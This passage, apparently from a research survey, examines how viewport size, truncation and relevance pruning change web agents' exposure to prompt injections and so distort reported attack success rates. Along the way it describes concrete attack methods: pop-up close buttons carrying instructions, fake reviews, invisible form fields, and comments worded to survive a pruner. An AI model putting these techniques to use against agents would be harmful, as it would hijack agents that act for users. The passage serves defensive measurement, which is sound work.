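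The step limit also limits exposure, because an agent with k steps to spare can see no further down the page than H + k × s. For example, if a task takes 12 of the 15 steps that Enomoto and colleagues allowed, an agent with a 720-pixel viewport and 500-pixel scrolls can see down to 2,220 pixels. The limit matters less for agents that stop early, as those on the news site did.

To see how much scrolling can affect a score, suppose that an agent makes each scroll it needs with probability 0.6, close to the figure for vertical swipes, and that it follows the injection in 30% of exposed runs. For the comment at 1,500 pixels, the results are:

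| Viewport height | Scrolls needed | Exposure rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 2 | 36% | 10.8% |
| 1,080 | 1 | 60% | 18% |
| 2,048 | 0 | 100% | 30% |

The model is equally vulnerable in all three rows. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents will not have a fixed probability of scrolling and their response to the comment may change with the size of the screenshot.

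A tester can avoid the problem by showing the agent a screen that already contains the injection. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,111 phone screenshots, rewriting reviews, posts and messages to carry the attacker's text. In each run, one of five models saw one screenshot and chose one action. The models' attack success rates ranged from 23.0% to 30.2%, and these rates do not depend on scrolling because the injection was on screen in every run. The rates may include some ordinary mistakes, since there were no matching runs on the clean screenshots.

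One of the attacker's goals in that test was to make the agent swipe, and success ranged from 7% to 50% depending on the model. An attacker could place a short text near the top of the page that makes the agent scroll to a longer one below the fold. Guo and colleagues stopped each run after one action, so they did not test whether this works.

### The 50-row table in ST-WebAgentBench

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) has 375 tasks on business software, and 80 of these put the answer in the screenshot or in the accessibility tree but not in both. In one, a script adds a 50-row table to a page of customer contacts, and the user asks for the name in row 45. The first screenshot shows roughly rows 1 to 33, so an agent that has only screenshots must scroll at least 12 rows and look again. The accessibility tree contains all 50 rows, so an agent that receives the tree can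 answer at once.

According to the benchmark's description, each of the 80 tasks is solvable in one format and unsolvable in the other. That is too strong for this task, since an agent with screenshots can solve it by scrolling, perhaps only once. The task tests whether the agent realizes it should scroll. It would be a fair test of vision alone only if the harness did not allow scrolling.

Levy and colleagues ran three agents, all using GPT-4o, and scored each on the benchmark as a whole. They do not report results by observation type for these tasks, so it is unknown how much the tree helps on the 50-row table.

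The same table would be useful for testing injection. If a tester plants an instruction in row 45, an agent that reads the tree sees it at the first step, whatever the user asks. An agent that reads screenshots sees it if the user asks about row 45 and the agent scrolls there, but probably not if the user asks about row 5. Comparing attack success rates on the two questions would show how much of a low rate comes from the choice of task.

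The benchmark's main results include a similar effect. It checks whether agents obey rules, such as asking the user before creating a group. One agent, WebVoyager, completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without breaking any rule. Levy and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent seldom reaching the points where the rules applied, rather than to caution.

### Where injections sit on real pages

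Khodayari and colleagues surveyed prompt injections on the web and recorded where those in ordinary HTML elements appeared on the page. They loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds, found the text and checked whether a person could see it. They classified 2,703 of these injections as hidden and 236 as visible. The rest were on pages that had changed or would not load.

Khodayari and colleagues list 1,802 injections as rendered outside the visible viewport, based on comparing each element's position with the viewport. They separately count 20 injections that were pushed off the page with large negative offsets, a well-known way of hiding text. They do not give the viewport's size or say whether they scrolled before checking. If they did not scroll, the 1,802 include ordinary text that a visitor would find by scrolling down.

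The category's spread across sites supports this reading. It covers 1,618 of the 1,735 pages with hidden injections and 131 of the 139 sites. The next most widespread technique, text in a color close to its background, appears on only 54 sites. So many unrelated sites are unlikely to have chosen the same way to hide text, but many could have put a notice for AI crawlers in a footer. An injection can also fall into several categories, for example by being both outside the viewport and too small to read, so the study does not establish how many were hidden by their position alone.

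Of the 236 visible injections, 69% were at the top left of the page, mostly in its header. Another 13.6% were on the left side of the body, and sidebars and footers had 1.3% or less. An agent's first screenshot would include text at the top left at almost any viewport height. But if the study counted everything below the first screen as hidden, the visible injections had to be near the top, and the 69% is weak evidence of where people place injections in general. About 163 injections were at the top left, compared with 1,802 outside the viewport.

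These positions are also a poor guide for tests with forum comments. The visible injections come from only 34 sites. Site operators added most of the injections in the survey, and they can place text wherever they like, but the position of a commenter's text depends on the number of earlier replies and how the site sorts them.

### Evidence on placement

No published prompt injection test appears to vary only the viewport height or only the vertical position of the injected text. The closest tests also changed something else or used harmless content.

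Yu and colleagues moved a harmless item to different places on copies of shopping, travel and news pages, without changing its content. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens, clicked the item in 25.6% of trials when it was first in the list and in 11.1% when it was last. The model's reasoning mentioned the item in 55.6% of trials when it was first and in 28.6% when it was last. The ratio of clicks to mentions fell much less, from 46% to 39%. Most of the drop in clicks therefore seems to come from trials in which the agent never considered the item, possibly because it had not scrolled that far. This estimate is rough because an agent can see an item without mentioning it.

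Position can also affect whether an agent acts on an item it has seen. When Yu and colleagues moved the item to a sidebar, OpenAI's computer-using agent still mentioned it in 45.0% of trials, down from 64.8%, but clicked it in only 5.5%, down from 36.4%. An agent might likewise see an injection in a sidebar without acting on it, and a tester who knew only the attack success rate could wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't seen it.

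*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) placed injections in different sections of profiles on a site called NetworkIn. It compared requests that sent the agent to a particular place with requests that gave only the goal. Attacks were generally less successful when the request named a place, except in the "About" section, where success rose from 52% to 59%. An agent sent to one section may skip the others, which would explain part of this pattern. But the sections also contain different kinds of text, and an instruction may look more natural in a long personal description than in a list of jobs, so the results don't isolate the effect of position.

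A direct experiment would vary only the viewport height and keep the model, task, injected text, window width and scroll distance the same. It would need two sets of runs, one with the comment 1,500 pixels down the page and one with it at the top, where it is visible at every height. If attack success rises with height in the first set and stays level in the second, exposure explains the rise. If success falls with height in the second set, the larger screenshot is making the comment easier to overlook, and the first set will understate the effect of exposure.

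## Length limits on HTML and accessibility trees

An agent that reads the accessibility tree can receive a comment 4,000 pixels down the page without scrolling, but it will miss the comment if the harness truncates the tree before reaching it. Truncation cuts an observation at a fixed length, regardless of content. It can hide a comment much as the bottom edge of a screenshot does, but the comment's position in the text matters instead of its position on the screen, and scrolling often does not help.

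### How AgentLab cuts a page

AgentLab is a toolkit for building and testing agents on BrowserGym, and researchers use its generic agent as a baseline for new designs. The agent assembles its full prompt and then counts the tokens. The prompt includes the user's request, the page text, a history of earlier steps, the list of available actions and an example of the answer format. Developers can limit the length of the whole prompt, not the page alone, but there is no limit by default.

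If the prompt is too long, the software shortens it in up to 20 passes, stopping once it fits. The first ten passes can shorten only parts other than the page, such as the history, so a long page can make the agent lose its record of earlier steps before any of the page is removed. Each later pass also removes text from the bottom of the HTML or the accessibility tree.

The default "shrink speed" is 0.3. If this means that each pass removes 30% of the remaining text, a page of 12,000 tokens shrinks to 8,400, then 5,880, then 4,116. If the limit is 5,000 tokens, the software stops at 4,116, having removed an instruction at token 4,500 that would have fit. Ten such passes leave 2.8% of a page, so the longest HTML on WorkArena, at 500,000 tokens, would still be about 14,000 tokens after the last pass.

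Elements at the end of the accessibility tree may not appear at the bottom of the screen, because the tree generally follows DOM order and style rules can display an element elsewhere. For example, scripts often add pop-ups at the end of the document, so a pop-up in the middle of the screen may be among the first elements removed. If the agent also receives a screenshot, the pop-up still reaches the model, because this truncation shortens only the text.

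AgentLab's documentation does not mention a notice telling the model that text is missing, but a tester can check the saved prompts for one. Without a notice, the model may take the shortened page for the whole page and not look for the rest. Scrolling will not recover the missing text if the harness captures the full tree at every step, because each new tree starts at the top of the document and is cut off in about the same place. The agent would have to shorten the page or change its order, for instance by collapsing replies or sorting the thread differently.

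Tokenizers split the same text differently, so two harnesses with a limit of 5,000 tokens can cut the same page at different words. AgentLab counts tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer unless the developer names another model.

### The survival rule

Under a cut at L tokens, content survives if it ends before token L. For an injection that begins after t tokens of page text and is ℓ tokens long, the condition is

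t + ℓ ≤ L

Here L is the length available for the page, which is the prompt limit minus the length of everything else in the prompt. As in the fold formula, ℓ should be measured to the end of the part that specifies the harmful action.

Suppose a page is P tokens long and the injection is equally likely to be anywhere on it. If L is smaller than P, the exposure rate is

(L − ℓ) ÷ (P − ℓ)

which is close to L ÷ P for a short injection. If L is at least P, every run that opens the page is exposed.

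Take an invented page of 12,000 tokens, a short injection, and a model that follows the injection in 40% of exposed runs. Assume that the agent always opens the page and never performs the harmful action unprompted. The reported attack success rate then depends on the limit as follows:

| Room for the page (tokens) | Exposure rate | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16.7% | 6.7% |
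| 5,000 | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| 8,000 | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| 12,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens more than doubles the reported rate, and all of the increase comes in the first 7,000 tokens. A harness builder who gives an older model 5,000 tokens and a newer one 40,000 could conclude that the older model resists injections better, although both models follow injections equally often when they receive them.

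The limit in a paper's methods section usually differs from L in this formula. If a 5,000-token limit covers the whole prompt, and the instructions and history take up 1,500 tokens, the page gets 3,500, which lowers the exposure rate to 29.2% and the attack success rate to 11.7%. Cutting the page in large steps also lowers the effective limit. In the AgentLab example, only 4,116 of the 5,000 tokens that would fit remain, so the attack success rate is 13.7%.

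To calculate exposure, a tester needs the length of each page and the position of each injection, not just the average page length. Suppose half the pages in a test have 3,000 tokens and half have 21,000, for an average of 12,000. A 5,000-token cut leaves the short pages whole and keeps 23.8% of each long one. The exposure rate is then 61.9%. The attack success rate is 24.8%, compared with 16.7% when every page has 12,000 tokens.

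Real injections are more likely to appear in some parts of a page than in others. In a forum that shows the newest comments first, an attacker's new comment is near the top and will survive almost any truncation. If the forum shows the oldest first, the same comment comes at the end of a long thread, where the harness starts cutting.

### Cutting the middle, paging and limiting text to the viewport

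A harness can also keep both ends of a text and remove the middle. A function published on Docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for the Rust programming language, keeps about 40% of the allowed length from the start and 40% from the end. It inserts a notice where the middle was and gives the total number of lines. With room for 5,000 tokens, this rule would keep the first 2,000 and the last 2,000 tokens of the 12,000-token page. An injection survives if

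t + ℓ ≤ 0.4 L or t ≥ P − 0.4 L

If an injection is equally likely to be anywhere on the page, exposure is about 33%. This rule keeps less text than a cut at the end, which is the only reason exposure is lower. The two rules differ more in which injections they keep. Under this rule, footer text and the newest comment in a thread sorted oldest first would reach the model.

Paging gives the model one part of the page and lets it request the rest. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a harness that caps the accessibility tree at a set length, such as 50,000 characters (roughly 12,500 tokens of English text). A notice in the shortened tree lists the missing range, such as elements 1001 to 5000, and the agent can request any part of it. The harness normally uses a small language model to select what to leave out, because cutting by length alone can remove important buttons and keep repetitive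 text.

Under paging, exposure depends partly on the agent's decisions, as with scrolling. If the agent requests the rest of the page in half of the runs where the injection is missing at first, the exposure rate in the invented case rises from 41.7% to 70.8%, and the attack success rate from 16.7% to 28.3%. Agents do make such requests. In a cost test of that harness, tool calls rose by 34% when the small model trimmed the pages, and *Building Browser Agents* attributes the increase to occasional requests for missing content.

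WebArena's option to limit every observation format to the viewport also shortens the text. Zhou and colleagues included it so that observations would fit models with short context windows or limits on image size. With this option on, an agent that reads text sees only the part of the page that a screenshot would show. AgentLab has a similar filter, off by default, that keeps only visible elements in the accessibility tree.

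Text limited to the viewport can still exceed the length limit. A dense table can fill one screen with thousands of tokens, and the harness may then truncate the visible text too. In that case, the injection has to be inside the viewport and end before token L.

The table applies the four methods to the invented page, with room for 5,000 tokens and a short injection at one of three positions.

| Method | At token 1,000 | At token 6,000 | At token 11,000 | How the agent can reach missing text |
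|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the end | present | absent | absent | make the page shorter or change its order |
| Cut the middle | present | absent | present | make the page shorter or change its order |
| Paging | present | absent at first | absent at first | request the missing range |
| Viewport limit | present if on screen | present if on screen | present if on screen | scroll |

When an injection crosses a boundary, truncation permanently removes the part beyond it, whereas paging lets the agent retrieve that part.

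### What truncation costs in ordinary tasks

Harness builders truncate pages because long inputs are expensive, and tests on ordinary tasks show what agents lose as a result. In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) ran AgentLab's generic agent with GPT-4.1, limiting its whole context to either 40,000 or 5,000 tokens. The agent attempted 330 tasks from WorkArena and 381 from WebArena.

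| Benchmark | Limit (tokens) | Page text removed | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 40,000 | 0% | 53.6% | $55.60 |
| WorkArena | 5,000 | 44% | 44.5% | $28.30 |
| WebArena | 40,000 | 2% | 36.5% | $59.00 |
| WebArena | 5,000 | 38% | 29.1% | $43.50 |

The tighter limit lowered success by 9.1 percentage points on WorkArena and by 7.4 on WebArena. Each success rate has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.7 points, so the losses are probably real but their size is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for WorkArena, 53.0% and 41.8%, which would make the loss 11.2 points. The smaller and cheaper GPT-4.1-mini did at least as well with the full tree as the larger model did under the 5,000-token limit, completing 47.9% of the WorkArena tasks and 31.3% of the WebArena tasks.

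The agent lost 38% to 44% of the text but only about a fifth of its successes. On WorkArena, this is partly because the longest pages belong to tasks the agent fails anyway. Kerboua and colleagues note that tasks such as sorting and filtering lists typically have pages longer than 4,000 tokens and remain unsolved whatever the size of the observation. With the 40,000-token limit, GPT-4.1 completed 15% of the sorting tasks and 6% of the filtering tasks. Together these make up 120 of the 330 tasks, so cutting their pages removed a lot of text but could reduce the number of successes only slightly.

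Task success is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent received the injection. An agent that performs almost as well as before may receive little more than half of each page. If an injection were equally likely to be anywhere on these pages, the 5,000-token limit would remove it from about 44% of observations on WorkArena and 38% on WebArena. A model that followed 40% of the injections it received would then have an attack success rate of about 22% on WorkArena and 25% on WebArena, assuming one observation of the page per run. Agents often observe a page more than once, but they still miss the injection if the tree is cut off before it at the same place each time.

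Observation length also differs between sites, which the averages don't show. Among WebArena observations of less than 10,000 tokens, the largest group that Kerboua and colleagues identified averaged 2,170 tokens, and a 5,000-token limit would leave many of those whole. Another group, mainly from the forum and the shop's administration pages, averaged 8,510 tokens, so at most 59% of a page of that length would fit. Strangers can post on forums, so a tight limit may remove a larger share of the text from pages an attacker can reach than from the benchmark as a whole.

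These are estimates, because the truncation experiment included no attacks. Kerboua and colleagues did run injection attacks to evaluate their pruning method, but their attack results do not include the agent with the 5,000-token limit. Running the same attacks on that agent, and logging whether it was exposed to the injected text, would show how much truncation alone lowers attack success.

### Silent loss and failed runs

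A page that is too long can also make a run fail, either because the software rejects the request or because the model produces no usable answer. A developer will usually notice this and may switch to a model with a longer context window. If the page is truncated instead, the model continues with the shortened page, possibly unaware that anything is missing, and the problem can go unnoticed as long as the agent completes enough of its tasks. An attack success rate over all runs counts both outcomes as unsuccessful attacks.

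The company that serves the model can also shorten the input after it leaves the harness. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that splits documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the input fits. The service never drops the last few messages of the conversation, and returns a "too many tokens" error if they don't fit. A harness that sends the page as a document may lose the injection silently, while one that puts a page that is too long in the latest message gets an error. If the injection is dropped silently, the harness's log still contains the full page, and a tester who relies on the log will record an exposure that did not happen. Comparing the log with the number of input tokens the service reports can reveal that text is missing.

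The summarization trials by Khodayari and colleagues show how much failures can matter. Each of 13 models received 100 pages in four formats, for 1,300 runs per format. Plain text is the page with its markup removed. The snapshot is Playwright's structured version of the rendered page, and the raw response is the HTML plus the HTTP headers. The last column here gives the rate recalculated over runs without errors.

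| Format | Followed the injection | Errors | Followed it, runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the errors to inputs too long for some models' context windows. They warn against reading the low rates for HTML and raw responses as better resistance, because in many cases the model failed before producing a usable answer. They are right about those runs, but the errors explain only a small part of the difference between formats. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to 1.4%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text.

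This correction assumes that the failed runs would have turned out like the others, but model size makes that doubtful. Across all formats, the three small models followed the injection in 4.2% of runs and had errors in 16.2%, compared with 0.6% and 3.9% for the two closed-source models. If the models most likely to comply are also the most likely to fail, the rate among runs without errors understates compliance.

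The published totals put a rough upper limit on this effect. The small models had 195 errors. A raw response is longer than the HTML it contains, so a page that is too long as HTML should also be too long as a raw response. At most about half of the errors (97) should therefore be on HTML. About 14 HTML runs followed the injection. If small models account for all 14, their rate in HTML runs without errors would be at most 14 in 203, or 6.9%. The same rate in their failed HTML runs would add about seven successes and raise the overall HTML rate to about 1.6%.

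Errors could matter much more for the small models alone. These models followed the injection in 8.0% of plain-text runs, which is not far above 6.9%. All 12 successful attacks on the medium-sized models were on plain text, a rate of 2.4%. By the same reasoning about errors, at least 358 of their 500 HTML runs finished normally. At the plain-text rate, the models would have followed the injection in about nine of these runs, but they followed it in none, so errors cannot explain the difference. The markup may have helped these models recognize the injection, as Khodayari and colleagues suggest, or the injection may have been easier to overlook in a longer input. Silent truncation is also possible, since it would not produce an error.

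Exposure also differed between the formats for a reason unrelated to length. About half of the injections in the full collection are in HTTP headers, which only the raw response includes. The 100 test injections came from this collection after duplicates were removed, so the share in headers may differ. If it was also half, at most half of the plain-text runs were exposed, and the rate among exposed runs was at least 7.8%. The raw response contains every injection before truncation, but it is the format most likely to exceed the length limit.

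### Long inputs that the model receives in full

Even without truncation, a model may make poor use of a long input. Truncation and poor use of long inputs can look the same in a test, because both lower the attack success rate as pages get longer. But if the input was not truncated, the run counts as exposed, and a failed attack is evidence about how the model handles long text.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, measured how long inputs affect ordinary tasks. They split each task into two parts, the second of which depended on information from the first, such as which airport the user had meant. Between the two parts, they added unrelated tasks to the agent's history, bringing the total context to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of runs without the unrelated tasks and in 2.7% with 150,000 tokens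 of context. The rate for o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. The information was still in the history, but the agents often got stuck repeating an action or lost track of what the user wanted.

The effect on injections is hard to predict from this. An agent that overlooks the user's earlier request may also overlook an attacker's comment, which would lower attack success. But agents that lost the original task usually continued with the most recent unrelated one, so an injection near the end of the input might succeed more often. The added text was history rather than page content, and an agent may handle a single long page differently. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, notes that very long pages can also push the developer's instructions out of the context window.

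A tester can separate the effect of truncation from weaker use of long inputs by putting the injection at the top of the page and adding harmless text below it. Cutting off the end of the page then never removes the injection, so any change in attack success as the page grows comes from how the model handles the longer input. In a second set of runs, with the injection at the bottom, both effects are present. If attack success drops sharply once the page exceeds the length limit L in the second set but not in the first, truncation is the likely cause, and the tester can check the saved prompts to confirm whether the injection was missing.

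## Pruning by relevance and its effect on attack success

Pruning removes the parts of an observation that a program or a second model judges irrelevant to the task, wherever they are on the page, whereas truncation depends on position. An attacker's comment at token 11,000 can therefore survive pruning while one at token 200 is removed. Because relevance depends on what the user asked for, the same comment may reach the model for one user and not for another. An attacker who can't control where a comment appears can still choose its wording, which affects whether it survives pruning.

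### How FocusAgent prunes a page

FocusAgent, the pruning method of Kerboua and colleagues, uses a small language model to shorten the accessibility tree before a larger model acts on it. The harness repeats the same procedure at every step:

1. It numbers the lines of the tree.
2. It sends the numbered tree and the user's request to the small model, usually GPT-4.1-mini.
3. The small model reasons about which lines matter and answers with ranges of line numbers.
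4. The harness deletes all other lines and marks each gap with a placeholder, such as "... pruned 181 lines ...".
5. The acting model, for example GPT-4.1, receives the shortened tree and picks an action.

In one task, the user wanted six Apple Watches from a hardware store. The small model kept line 1, lines 38 to 40, the link to the hardware section (lines 144 to 164) and the shopping cart (lines 225 to 239). It outputs only line numbers, so it cannot reword anything. Any injection that survives pruning is intact, so a tester can find it by searching the pruned tree for the attacker's exact words, a method that does not work with summaries.

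The standard prompt instructs the small model to keep any line it is unsure about. A stricter prompt, which instructed it to drop such lines, lowered success on forum tasks from 52.6% to 47.8%. The standard prompt may also let more injections through, but Kerboua and colleagues did not test this.

On ordinary tasks, pruning removed more text than a 5,000-token limit, yet the agent completed more tasks. With GPT-4.1, FocusAgent cut 51% of the text on WorkArena and completed 51.5% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% under the limit. On WebArena it cut 59% and completed 32.3%, compared with 29.1%, though this difference could be due to chance. Pruning requires an extra model call, which adds an average of 7.6 seconds to a step that otherwise takes 2.5 seconds.

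### Banners, pop-ups and look-alike tasks

Kerboua and colleagues tested the method on 114 tasks from WebArena's copy of Reddit, using DoomArena, a framework that adds attacks to web pages. Two of the attacks instruct the agent to verify its identity at another web address, and they succeed if the agent tries to go there. The banner attack puts the instructions in an image's text description. The pop-up attack puts them in the name of the pop-up's close button, where the agent reads them but a person sees only an "x". A third attack uses a banner to give the agent a different task, built from the same template as the user's own.

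The table gives the attack success rates for an agent with no defenses, one with a warning about attacks in its prompt, and one with both the warning and pruning. GPT-4.1-mini did all the pruning.

| Acting model | Attack | No defense | Warning | Warning and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Banner | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Pop-up | 90.4% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Similar task | 66.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% |
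| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Banner | 10.5% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pop-up | 81.6% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Banner | 100% | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Pop-up | 100% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Similar task | 97.4% | 56.1% | 1.0% |

Comparing the agent with pruning to the one with only a warning gives a rough estimate of what pruning adds. For GPT-4.1, the warning alone lowered the success rate of pop-up attacks by 17 percentage points, and the rate with pruning was another 72 points lower. The warning made almost no difference to the success rate of banner attacks, so nearly all of the reduction there came with pruning.

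However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning by relevance. In the paper's appendix, the small model's prompt contains the pruning agent's warning and an instruction to remove attack text, so the model was screening for attacks as well as judging relevance. The printed prompt also lacks the rule about keeping uncertain lines. Kerboua and colleagues did not attack the ordinary version of FocusAgent, which prunes without the warning, so it is unknown how many of the 72 points would come from pruning by relevance alone.

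With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning alone worked at least as well as the version with pruning. No attacks succeeded with the warning alone, while three banner attacks and one pop-up attack succeeded with pruning. These differences are small enough to be chance, and a result of 0 in 114 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%. Task completion differed more. Under the pop-up attack, Claude completed 20.2% of the user's tasks with the warning alone and 1.8% with pruning.

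### Blocked pages and nearly empty pages

Pruning caused that difference by hiding the only way to close the pop-up. The injected instructions were part of the close button's name, and the small model can only keep or drop a whole line, so dropping the injection also removed the button. The pop-up then stayed open for the rest of the run and blocked clicks on the page behind it. GPT-4.1 with pruning also completed only 2.0% of its tasks under this attack, down from 51.8% without an attack. Although the attack success rate was 1.0%, an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded in nearly every run.

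Pruning preserved much more of the agent's ability to complete tasks under banner attacks, since banners don't block the page. With pruning, GPT-4.1 completed 42.1% of tasks under the banner attack, compared with 34.8% without a defense, and 47.4% under the similar-task attack, compared with 5.3%.

Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the injected text from an element while leaving the element in place. One of their formats comes close to this by keeping only the identifier and role of each irrelevant line, so the acting model's input would show that a button exists but not its name. On WorkArena without attacks, this format did as well as the full tree (53.9% against 53.6%). It removed only 22% of the text, too little to save much money, and they did not test it against pop-ups.

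The few attacks that succeeded were mostly on pages with little other content. In some runs the agent got a "404 Not Found" page after visiting an address that did not exist, and in others it opened an image file directly. The injection then made up most of the tree, and the small model kept it. An attacker might be able to cause this deliberately, for example by posting a broken link.

### Lower exposure or a more resistant agent

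Without defenses, Qwen3-235B followed the banner and the pop-up in 100% of runs, so the injection must have reached it every time. The other models used the same harness on the same site, so they were probably exposed in almost every run too. Their attack success rates without pruning are therefore close to how often they follow an injection that reaches them.

If GPT-4.1 still follows 90.4% of the pop-ups it receives, an attack success rate of 1.0% after pruning means that it received one in about 1.1% of runs. The same calculation gives 2.8% for banners. Since a pop-up stayed open throughout a run, the small model must have removed it at nearly every step. The agent became safer because the acting model rarely received the attack, and there is no evidence that the acting model became more resistant to it. A developer who turned off pruning to save 7.6 seconds per step would probably see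 a success rate near 90% again.

The calculation is less reliable for Claude. Banner attacks succeeded in 3 of 114 runs. Dividing that rate by Claude's undefended rate of 10.5% would imply an exposure rate of 25%, although the same small model did the pruning. Three successes are too few for a good estimate. Claude may also have been more likely to follow an injection on a nearly empty page because there was little else to act on. Kerboua and colleagues do not report how often injected text survived pruning, but they note that some may remain in the pruned tree.

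By contrast, Claude with only a warning was almost certainly exposed to the injection in every run and never followed it, so its 0% attack success rate is evidence of resistance to these attacks. In a table, that rate looks nearly the same as the 0.9% achieved with pruning.

### Attacks on the pruning model

The small model reads the whole page, including the attacker's text, so pruning exposes that model to the attack first. The attack reaches the acting model only if the small model keeps it. An attacker could write a comment designed to be kept, for instance by claiming that the next lines contain the page's only working reply button. At this stage, the attacker can at most control which lines survive, but that could be enough to keep the malicious comment and delete an honest reply that warns against it.

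The similar-task attack was meant to make the small model's choice harder, but it succeeded in only 0.9% of runs with GPT-4.1. However, its text was not written to persuade the small model to keep particular lines, and the small model had the user's real request for comparison and an instruction to remove attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows the harness prunes pages and adapts to the pruning.

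*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a defense that limits what the pruning model can read. It labels each element by who wrote it: the site's developer, a user, a seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. The labelling model sees an element and the elements that contain it, but not its contents or neighbors. If it finds a heading or class name such as "review-card", it marks everything inside as user content without reading it. A separate model decides from the user's request alone which kinds of content the task needs. The harness removes the rest and makes the needed user content read-only, so the agent can't click anything in it.

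Across three pop-up attacks on WebArena, Prismata lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, it lowered task success from 29.9% to 26.6%. Villa and Tan also tried adaptive attacks on 20 tasks. These succeeded in 65% to 100% of runs without the defense and in none with it. However, zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 14%.

Villa and Tan report that the defense removed attacks or made them read-only 93.1% of the time on average. They report this separately from attack success because an attack can also fail when the defense misses it and the agent ignores it. The 93.1% figure is close to a measure of exposure, but it includes read-only text, which the model still receives. These attacks succeeded only if the agent interacted with the injected content, and an agent cannot click a read-only element. A low attack success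 rate could therefore mean that the model never saw the attack, ignored it, or tried to click and was blocked.

### Injections in text the task needs

Pruning by relevance offers little protection when the injected text is relevant to the user's request. The comment in the forum example is disguised as installation instructions, so a pruning model that kept the thread's installation advice would probably keep the comment too. DoomArena's demand for an identity check is unrelated to any of the 114 tasks, so it is much easier to discard.

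In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi demonstrates such an attack with a single fake product review. When a user asked Claude for Chrome to summarize the reviews on the page, the agent ordered a product the user had not requested. A relevance pruner would have to keep the reviews, including the fake one, for the agent to summarize them.

Agents may also be most likely to obey injected instructions in tasks of this kind. *AutoDojo* (2026) grouped the tasks in a benchmark for tool-using agents by how much they left to outside content. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups.

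How effective a pruner appears can then depend on the mix of tasks. As a hypothetical example, suppose that on tasks that don't need the text around the injection, the injection survives pruning in 5% of runs and the model follows 40% of those that survive. The attack success rate on those tasks is 2%. On tasks that do need the text, suppose the injection survives in 90% of runs and the model follows 80%, for a rate of 72%. The overall rate would be 9% if one task in ten were of the second kind, and 2% if none were. A benchmark that places injections only in irrelevant banners leaves out the second kind, so it understates the attack success rate.

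In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter harness that replaces all untrusted content with labeled placeholders, even when the task needs that content. To learn what a review says, the agent sends a question to an isolated model, which reads the review and can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The attacker's sentences therefore cannot reach the agent if the harness has labeled every untrusted element correctly. None of the attacks they tried succeeded.

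The attacker can still make the isolated model give a false answer, for example that a bad product has good reviews. Because the acting model never received an injection, the 0% rate does not measure how Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, two of the models tested, would have responded to one.

### Element rankers and the Environmental Injection Attack

An element ranker is an older kind of pruner that usually needs less compute. It scores pieces of a page against the user's request and keeps the top k. Some rankers count shared keywords, and others compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. An injection stays in the pruned page only if the piece that contains it ranks in the top k. Repeating words that the user's request is likely to contain would raise that piece's score.

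An injection can also survive pruning if it shares a chunk with relevant text, as when an injected comment sits next to a useful reply. Kerboua and colleagues tested keyword and embedding rankers on chunks of 200 or 400 tokens. With the keyword ranker, their agent completed 53.3% of WorkArena tasks using 400-token chunks and 45.8% using 200-token chunks. The larger chunks preserved more of the context the agent needed, but they would also keep more unrelated text. Kerboua and colleagues did not test either kind of ranker under attack.

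The Environmental Injection Attack, from *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025), may work only if the injected text survives pruning. The attack adds an invisible form field carrying a message such as "This is the right place to input the recipient name." Its target is SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action from a screenshot and then chooses a matching element from a text list of options. If a ranker had shortened that list, the injected field could succeed only by ranking high enough to stay on it.

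The paper does not mention an element ranker or report how often the injected field was among the options. The published success rates, which reach 70% with GPT-4V, are therefore not evidence that the attack passes a ranker. One version of the attack does seem well suited to passing one. It copies the real field and adds the message to the copy, so a ranker would probably score the two about equally.

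Attack success, averaged over models and versions of the attack, fell from 39% when the injected field was just above the real one to 6% when it was at the bottom of the page. Liao and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the agent's preference for the option it meets first. If the list omitted some elements, the difference could also be partly due to the agent being shown the field less often when it was at the bottom.

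A second experiment in the paper shows the effect of exposure more clearly. The attacker tried to make the agent type the user's entire request into the field. The invisible version never succeeded because SeeAct decides what to type from the screenshot alone, where the injected text was not visible. Raising the text's opacity from 0 to 20% increased the success rate with GPT-4V to as much as 16%. The two other models stayed at zero, which Liao and colleagues attribute to weaker text recognition and instruction following.

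### Measuring what a pruner keeps

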